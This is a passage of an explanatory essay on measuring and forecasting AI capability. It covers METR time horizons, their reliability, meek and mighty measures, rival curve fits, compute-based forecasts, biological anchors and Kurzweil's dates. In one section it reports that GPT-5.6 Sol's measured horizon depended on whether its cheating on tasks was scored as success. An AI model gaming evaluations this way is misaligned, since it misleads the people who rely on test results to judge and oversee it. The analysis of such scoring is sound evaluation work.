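The simple model with a constant error rate predicts a ratio of about three instead of five, so real success rates fall more gradually than the model predicts as tasks get longer. One reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two and a quarter hours in METR's first series of measurements. Among tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

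A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

The horizons have grown enormously, as figures from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder show:

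| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The estimates in the last two rows are much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. A model that solves nearly all the tasks fails too few of them to show where its limit is, so even a measure with no ceiling in principle can be limited by the tasks available.

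The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

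### How reliable the horizons are

Measuring how long people take is hard for long tasks. When METR (2026) released its current task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking account of people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

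*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, almost the same as METR's. Its time horizons for individual models are several times METR's figures, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of that range and o1's was just above the top, so part of the tenfold growth between them probably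 reflects the tasks more than the models.

How cheating is scored can affect the result more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

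### Success rates on real research tasks

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeed alone on the company's own research tasks, grouped by the time a person would need:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

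These are success rates at set lengths, so they should follow S-curves. Both are in the middle of their curves, where gains in percentage points are largest.

Fitting a curve of METR's type to the four numbers gives a very rough estimate of the time horizon. I take the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.

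In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. This evidence supports Naam on the length of the horizon, since a 50% horizon of about two hours is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies, but that comparison uses the horizon at 80% success. At 50% success, the rough estimate above grows at nearly METR's pace.

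A task's length is also only one aspect of its difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Measures that converge and measures that don't

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing developers. Suppose two companies start with equally good models. One triples its spending on training every year, while the other has a fixed budget and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at MIT ask whether the second company ever catches up. They call a measure "meek" if the gap it shows eventually closes, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

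Let C₀ be the compute that both companies start with. After t years the fixed-budget company has an effective compute of a^t × C₀ and the frontier company has b^t × C₀, where b > a > 1. With hardware price-performance growing by 36% a year, algorithms improving 2.8-fold and frontier spending tripling, a is about 3.8 and b about 11.4. A measure P, which gives performance for each amount of effective compute, is meek if

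P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting point and every pair of growth rates.

Any measure with a ceiling is meek, provided that more compute never lowers performance. Both companies' compute grows without limit, so their scores rise towards the same ceiling and the gap between them must shrink to zero. This includes every test scored from 0 to 100%.

Without a ceiling, the result depends on how fast the measure grows:

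| Performance grows as | Gap between the two companies |
|---|---|
| A power of C | Grows exponentially |
| log₁₀ C | Grows in a straight line, by 0.48 a year |
| ln(ln C) | Settles at 0.60 |
| The square root of ln(ln C) | Shrinks to zero |

Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than ln(ln C), the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming that its growth is reasonably regular. This is the boundary because of what the two logarithms do to exponential growth. The first turns b^t × C₀ into t × ln b + ln C₀, which grows linearly. After many years, the ratio of the two companies' values is close to ln b / ln a, or 1.82. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a nearly constant difference of ln 1.82, or 0.60.

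ln(ln C) grows so slowly that, starting from 10^25 operations, compute must reach about 10^68 to raise it by one. An unbounded measure that keeps improving noticeably with compute will therefore almost always be mighty. Nines of reliability are an example if error falls as a power of compute, because the number of nines then rises with log C.

One set of results can give both outcomes. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. With the growth rates above, the fixed-budget company moves along that trend at 55% of the frontier's pace. Their formulas give these values, counted from the release of GPT-4:

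| Year | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap between the two companies on one-hour tasks widens to about 34 points in the middle of year 4, then shrinks to less than a point by year 12, when the frontier horizon is about 600 times as long. The leader's advantage can therefore grow for several years even if the companies converge in the long run. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and aren't a forecast, and actual horizons have grown faster than this.

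The argument assumes that everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms, which is less true if leading companies keep their best methods secret. Secrecy delays convergence but doesn't prevent it as long as some progress spreads. The argument also assumes that frontier spending keeps growing exponentially, which requires revenue to keep up. If compute grows only as a power of time, each measure keeps its classification as meek or mighty, though gaps take longer to close. Under even slower growth, an unbounded measure might converge too.

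A measure with no ceiling in theory can also have one in practice. Giving a board-game program more time per move eventually stops raising its Elo rating. METR's time horizons have likewise shown sharply diminishing returns to extra computation during a task. The theorem applies to the actual relationship between performance and compute, so a measure's name isn't enough to determine whether it is meek.

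### Choosing a measure by what users value

The same cheap AI model can be catching up with the frontier model on one measure of capability but not on another. A programmer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this programmer will eventually find a cheap model almost as good as the best. Another programmer, who wants to hand over the longest possible project at a tolerable risk of failure, will keep benefiting from the frontier model.

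The harm a mistake causes can matter as much as how often mistakes happen. Suppose the share of cases in which a model misbehaves halves every two years, but the harm per case doubles every year because more capable models do more damage. The expected harm then doubles every two years, even though the model's score on a safety test keeps improving.

Whether a model has passed a threshold is often what matters for policy. If a model can already guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, further improvement may add little to the danger, and developers with small budgets will eventually build models that can do the same. Limiting a rival's access to chips would then only delay the rival from reaching that capability. If the danger instead grows with the number of targets an attacker can reach, the same limits could preserve a lasting gap in capability.

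The meek and mighty categories don't cover rewards that depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of 0.1 points is worth as much as a lead of 30. The frontier company could win every such contract even as the gap in scores shrinks towards zero.

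## Forecasting when the trend depends on the measure

Converting a whole forecast from one measure to another changes the number that describes the gain, but not the date. Suppose a forecaster expects a calculation that takes eight hours today to take one hour in 2030. This is the same as expecting machines to be eight times as fast in 2030, which is a gain of three doublings on a logarithmic scale.

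Applying a monotone transformation to both a forecast and its threshold doesn't change the date when the forecast reaches the threshold. If y(t) is the forecast, θ is the threshold and g is an increasing function such as the logarithm, then y(t) reaches θ at the same time as g(y(t)) reaches g(θ). Converting times to speeds reverses the order, since a shorter time is a higher speed, but the crossing date is the same.

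The date does move if the forecaster converts only the past data and then draws a new straight line through them.

### Three forecasts from the same data

Suppose a task takes eight hours in year 0, four in year 2 and two in year 4. A forecaster extends the last step in a straight line to year 6:

| Scale | Last step | Time in year 6 | Reaches one hour | Reaches half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
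| Running time | 2 hours less | 0 hours | Year 5 | Year 5.5 |
| Speed (year 0 = 1) | 2 units more | 1.33 hours | Year 8 | Year 16 |
| Logarithm of speed | 1 doubling more | 1 hour | Year 6 | Year 8 |

Only the logarithmic line passes through all three points, which is some reason to prefer it here. Real data are noisier, so the trend may look about equally straight on several scales.

Averages also depend on the scale. If one expert expects a task to take one hour and another expects four, their average is 2.5 hours. Averaging the speeds gives 1.6 hours, and averaging the logarithms gives two. Medians and other percentiles of a probability distribution convert without any such change, so they are safer to report than means. (When times become speeds, the 10th percentile becomes the 90th.)

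Changing the scale affects the size of an error most of all. Suppose a forecaster predicts a time horizon of two minutes for a model that reaches four minutes, and eight hours for a later model that reaches 16 hours. Both forecasts are too low by a factor of two, so the errors are equal on a logarithmic scale. In hours, the second error is 240 times as large. A method that minimizes squared errors in hours gives it 57,600 times the weight, so the early models hardly affect the fitted curve.

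### A hyperbola for METR's time horizons

This difference in weighting settled a dispute over METR's data. After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, an analyst posted a hyperbolic fit online:

H = C / (t* − t)^q

H is the 50% time horizon, t* is the date when it becomes infinite, and q sets how abruptly that happens. The analyst found this curve fitted much better than an exponential. The horizon would become infinite in November 2025 if q was 1, May 2026 if it was 2, and November 2026 if it was 3.

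Another reader checked the code and found that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola by minimizing squared errors in the horizons, but the exponential by minimizing squared errors in their logarithms. The analyst had then judged both curves by their errors in the horizons, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. With q at 2, the total error was 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.3 for the exponential. When the reader fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When the reader fitted both to the logarithms, the hyperbola's error was 6.9 and the exponential's was 1.3. The analyst accepted the correction.

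METR had reached the same result with models released up to March 2025, which an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. All three of the analyst's dates have also passed, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours.

A later claim of hyperbolic growth is about a different quantity. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accepts that METR's own horizons probably grow exponentially, but proposes measuring models relative to people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human level.

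This number can explode without any dramatic change in the model. Suppose a model's odds of success on one-hour tasks are twice a person's, but fall faster as tasks get longer. If the model's odds fall as t^(−b) and people's as t^(−p), where t is the task length in hours, the two are equal when

t = 2^(1 / (b − p))

When b − p is 0.5, the human-relative horizon is four hours. At 0.1 it is 1,024 hours, at 0.05 it is about a million hours, and at zero it is infinite. If b fell steadily, the exponent of the horizon would therefore grow hyperbolically. A commenter objected that b hasn't changed steadily from one model to the next. The value of b determines the ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, and that ratio has varied erratically, reaching 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5.

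### An S-curve for the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which each month adds less than the one before, was June 6, 2025.

Ge and colleagues also minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves. Their S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, and they present a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

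They also offer a reason to expect one. In their model, a time horizon is the product of a language model's basic ability and the benefit it gets from reasoning at length before it answers, and each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate that basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage, and levels off after the last midpoint. Continued exponential growth therefore requires a supply of new advances, much as the hardware trend relied on new technologies replacing old ones.

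That argument is reasonable, but the simple S-curve was already doubtful when they published it. METR's estimates for models from around June 2025, the curve's midpoint, were about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of twice that, a little over three hours. In December 2025, METR had published a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, although the confidence interval began at 1.8 hours. Later in February 2026, METR added a much higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected to about 12 hours in March.

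*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this forecast as its main example of predicting a slowdown too early. It also cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off, and yearly forecasts that growth in solar power was about to stop. The fact that every exponential trend must end is a poor reason to expect one to end now.

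For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay suggests Lindy's law, which assumes that the trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If it is *a* years old, the chance that it continues for at least *s* more years is

a / (a + s)

If the AI trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old and has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. But the result depends on what counts as the same trend. If it is dated from the first reasoning models in 2024, the chance that it ends within two years is 50%. The law is useful mainly as a check on confident predictions of an imminent slowdown.

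When one S-curve fails, that is evidence against its ceiling, but an S-curve with a different ceiling could still be right. A curve with a ceiling of a thousand hours, for example, would fit the early data about as well as an exponential does. One reason METR gives for not fitting logistic curves is that small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings.

### How the choice of tasks moves the date

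Forecasters who agree that progress is exponential can still predict different dates, because the doubling time depends on which tasks are measured and the year the trend starts from. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

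Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new tasks. A horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is five doublings away:

| Trend | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old or new tasks | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | May 2027 |
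| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | February 2027 |

These dates come from simple extrapolation and span 17 months. With the new tasks, moving the starting year from 2023 to 2024 makes the date seven months earlier.

The 50% horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to each model's results. METR (2026) tried about a dozen alternatives, and the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. The standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 50% horizon is therefore not fully reliable, in the sense used earlier for benchmarks, because a better performance can get a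 lower score.

Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A trend that is straight on METR's task-length scale therefore bends when plotted by difficulty, and forecasters who extend one line will disagree with those who extend the other.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 test for acceleration avoids the unequal comparison that undermined the first hyperbolic fit. For each of its four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and scored them all on the same scale. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked the predictions against later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

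With so few models, one unusual result could change the ranking. Epoch AI therefore left out observations in turn and counted a curve among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

On the three measures where progress had sped up, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which started higher, and one for all other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

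Epoch AI used the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well as the pair of lines. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up on tasks in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence about whether it is still speeding up. The pair of lines also could not have predicted the change, because nobody can fit a trend for reasoning models before any exist.

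The result can also depend on which models a forecaster counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.) With public models alone, the data could be read as a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Adding unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. METR's own range is 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

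The size of the Mythos jump also depends on the measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the model looks far above trend on METR's 50% horizon but close to trend on Epoch AI's capability index. The model also came near the limit of METR's tasks only at 50% success, and it still has plenty of room to improve when 80% is required.

### Forecasting from growth in compute

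All of these forecasts extend a curve through time, as if the calendar caused progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead asked what would happen to time horizons if AI companies' computing power grew more slowly. They start with

H = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and F converts effective compute into a time horizon. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, E:

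rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much experiments help, and a larger β means good ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, it follows that

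growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute goes from growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.35, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14.

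To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms hardly change within a family, so a logarithmic plot of horizon against compute should give a straight line. The plot was nearly straight, with a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

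They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. On those projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, growing from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% success.

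The forecast's dates are now less useful than its method, because horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time it started from. The method's most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more, but the model explicitly excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. According to thezvi, METR concluded that AI systems' own research probably caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. If so, the growth of research labor now depends on AI quality, and slower compute growth might delay progress less than the rule predicts.

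### Biological anchors

Forecasting when a threshold will be reached is harder when nobody knows where it is. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. Her method, called biological anchors, spreads probability over the amounts of compute that might be enough, forecasts how much effective compute developers will have each year, and adds up the probability below that amount.

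The anchors are guesses based on nature. Most start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how long the AI must work on a task before it learns whether it succeeded. The highest is 10^45 operations, an estimate of all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. Training GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Cotra's weighted combination gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten.

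The arithmetic is the same as for the practical-program count, with probability in place of programs. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, the cumulative probability rises by 4.6 percentage points a year and reaches 50% after 10.8 years. With 10.7-fold annual growth, it rises by 8.6 points a year and reaches 50% after 5.8 years.

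Those two growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold growth a year, while later figures from Epoch AI implied 10.7-fold. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well. The main error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was threefold a year. Putting the new figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model moves its central date from 2043 to 2030.

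The error came largely from the choice of measure. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which tracked how much compute developers needed to match a 2012 result, and then assumed somewhat slower progress than the study had found. Progress on an old, fairly easy task did not predict progress at the frontier well. Cotra had acknowledged spending less research time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

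Critics raised several objections when the report came out:

- **The brain may be irrelevant.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the anchors had little to do with how people would build AI, and that new methods would probably make the calculation obsolete. No such break with existing methods had occurred by early 2026, in the review's judgment, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s.
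- **A few inputs do most of the work.** The blogger nostalgebraist thought that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law turned out not to be the weak point, but the general criticism was correct, because one badly estimated input was enough to move the result by decades.
- **The range is too narrow.** Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values for important rates instead of distributions. In the example above, a forecaster who is certain of 3.6-fold growth gives a 23% chance within five years. One who thinks 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold equally likely gives 33%.

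Effective compute also assumes a fixed exchange rate between old algorithms and new ones. If the algorithms of 2020 could never produce transformative AI, however large the computer, no number of 2020-equivalent operations would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that the exchange rate changes with the size of the model, which makes this a serious concern.

Spreading probability over orders of magnitude is still a sensible way to handle an unknown threshold. The choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. According to the review, the forecast barely changes if you keep only the most plausible anchor, which is based on a human brain and tasks that take hours to days.

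### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts rely more directly on hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's, by 2029. A technological singularity would follow in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the second date:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
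2. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, so it will add at least 10^26 calculations per second each year. By Kurzweil's estimate, this equals all living human brains combined.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new hardware will equal a billion times all human intelligence.

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 15 years requires price-performance to double every six months. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, it would take 52 years. Progress also looks likely to reach the starting point late. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that $1,000 buys a peak of about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, which would grow to 10^17 in about 2043 at the same rate. Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep rising, but for the price of calculation it has not risen nearly enough to match his forecast.

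The link from hardware to a singularity is weaker still. AI Impacts finds no reason why the decisive moment should come at a billion times human brainpower rather than at equality in the early 2030s, which supposedly changes much less. The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil argued separately that software would arrive in time because brain scans were doubling in resolution every year and scientists would soon reverse-engineer the brain. Today's language models instead came from training on huge amounts of text. The 2029 prediction could therefore prove roughly right even though an important part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

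Computers reach a given level of power on the same date whether people measure usefulness in operations or in their logarithm. A program that needs 10^20 operations therefore becomes practical in the same year on either scale. The usual reply to Kurzweil is that usefulness grows only with the logarithm of computing power, as in Claasen's law, so a billionfold increase amounts to nine equal tenfold steps. The logarithmic scale makes the later steps look smaller, but one of them could still be very important.

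Whether progress becomes explosive depends on whether better computing speeds up its own improvement. Suppose that computing power, S, grows at a percentage rate proportional to its usefulness for research, U:

| Usefulness for research | Growth of computing power |
|---|---|
| U stays constant | Exponential |
| U = log S | Double exponential, finite at every date |
| U = a positive power of S | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

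Growth here is superexponential even if usefulness is logarithmic, because usefulness raises the percentage growth rate. Growth is much milder in the Princeton CITP example because the logarithm there sets the absolute amount gained each year. The two sides could agree that usefulness is logarithmic and still disagree about a singularity, because they disagree about how usefulness feeds back into research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

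For most of computing history there was little sign of runaway feedback. The cost of a calculation fell faster in some decades than in others, and the decline slowed after 2005 even though engineers had far better computers. The recent speedup at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that feedback has become important in AI. But that evidence covers about a year of one company's models, and METR's published summary leaves out its analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

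### A procedure for forecasting

A forecast should start from the decision it will inform. For example, a software company in February 2026 might want to know when it can give eight-hour jobs to an AI agent that fails at no more than one in five.

**The right measure depends on the decision.** The company needs an 80% horizon of eight hours. By METR's corrected figures, the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, so eight hours was almost three doublings away. The same model's 50% horizon had just reached 12 hours, which might wrongly suggest that the company could start at once.

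The company's own jobs may also be less tidy than METR's tasks. Success rates on its own work, like those OpenAI now publishes, would be better data. Any jobs that depend on judgment, such as choosing a research direction, need a separate forecast because, as Newsroom America notes, trial-and-error training is harder to apply to them.

The company should model what has caused the doublings and ask whether those causes will continue. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute would double the wait, while faster research by AI systems could shorten it. A forecast with separate assumptions for compute, algorithms and research labor is also easier to correct later. In the biological anchors forecast, for example, one wrong input accounted for most of the error.

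**Test rival curves on data they have not seen.** The company can pretend that it is August 2025 and use the rounded horizons given earlier, which are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. It then forecasts the best horizon in February 2026 and compares the results with the 12 hours that METR measured:

| Curve | Forecast | Error in hours | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
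| Straight line through o1 and GPT-5 | 4.75 hours | 7.25 | 2.5 |
| Exponential through GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 6.6 hours | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Exponential through o1 and GPT-5 | 9.3 hours | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Hyperbola (q = 1) through o1 and GPT-5 | Infinite since October 2025 | – | – |

This test rules out the hyperbola. It counts only slightly against the straight line, because the confidence interval for METR's 12-hour estimate starts at five hours. It can't distinguish between the two exponentials. More held-out results would help if every curve were tested on the same data with the same measure of error. Errors in hours suit a company whose losses grow with each hour of wasted work, while errors expressed as factors suit one that only needs to know the year.

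Testing curves on held-out data also guards against using too many parameters. METR withheld one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well different curves predicted each model's results on it. Success curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, slightly better than the standard version, which fits a separate slope for each model.

The two remaining exponentials double every 5.3 and 3.7 months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, three doublings take between 11 and 16 months, so the company could expect to hand over eight-hour jobs between January and June 2027. If compute growth halved immediately, the same calculation would give a date between December 2027 and October 2028.
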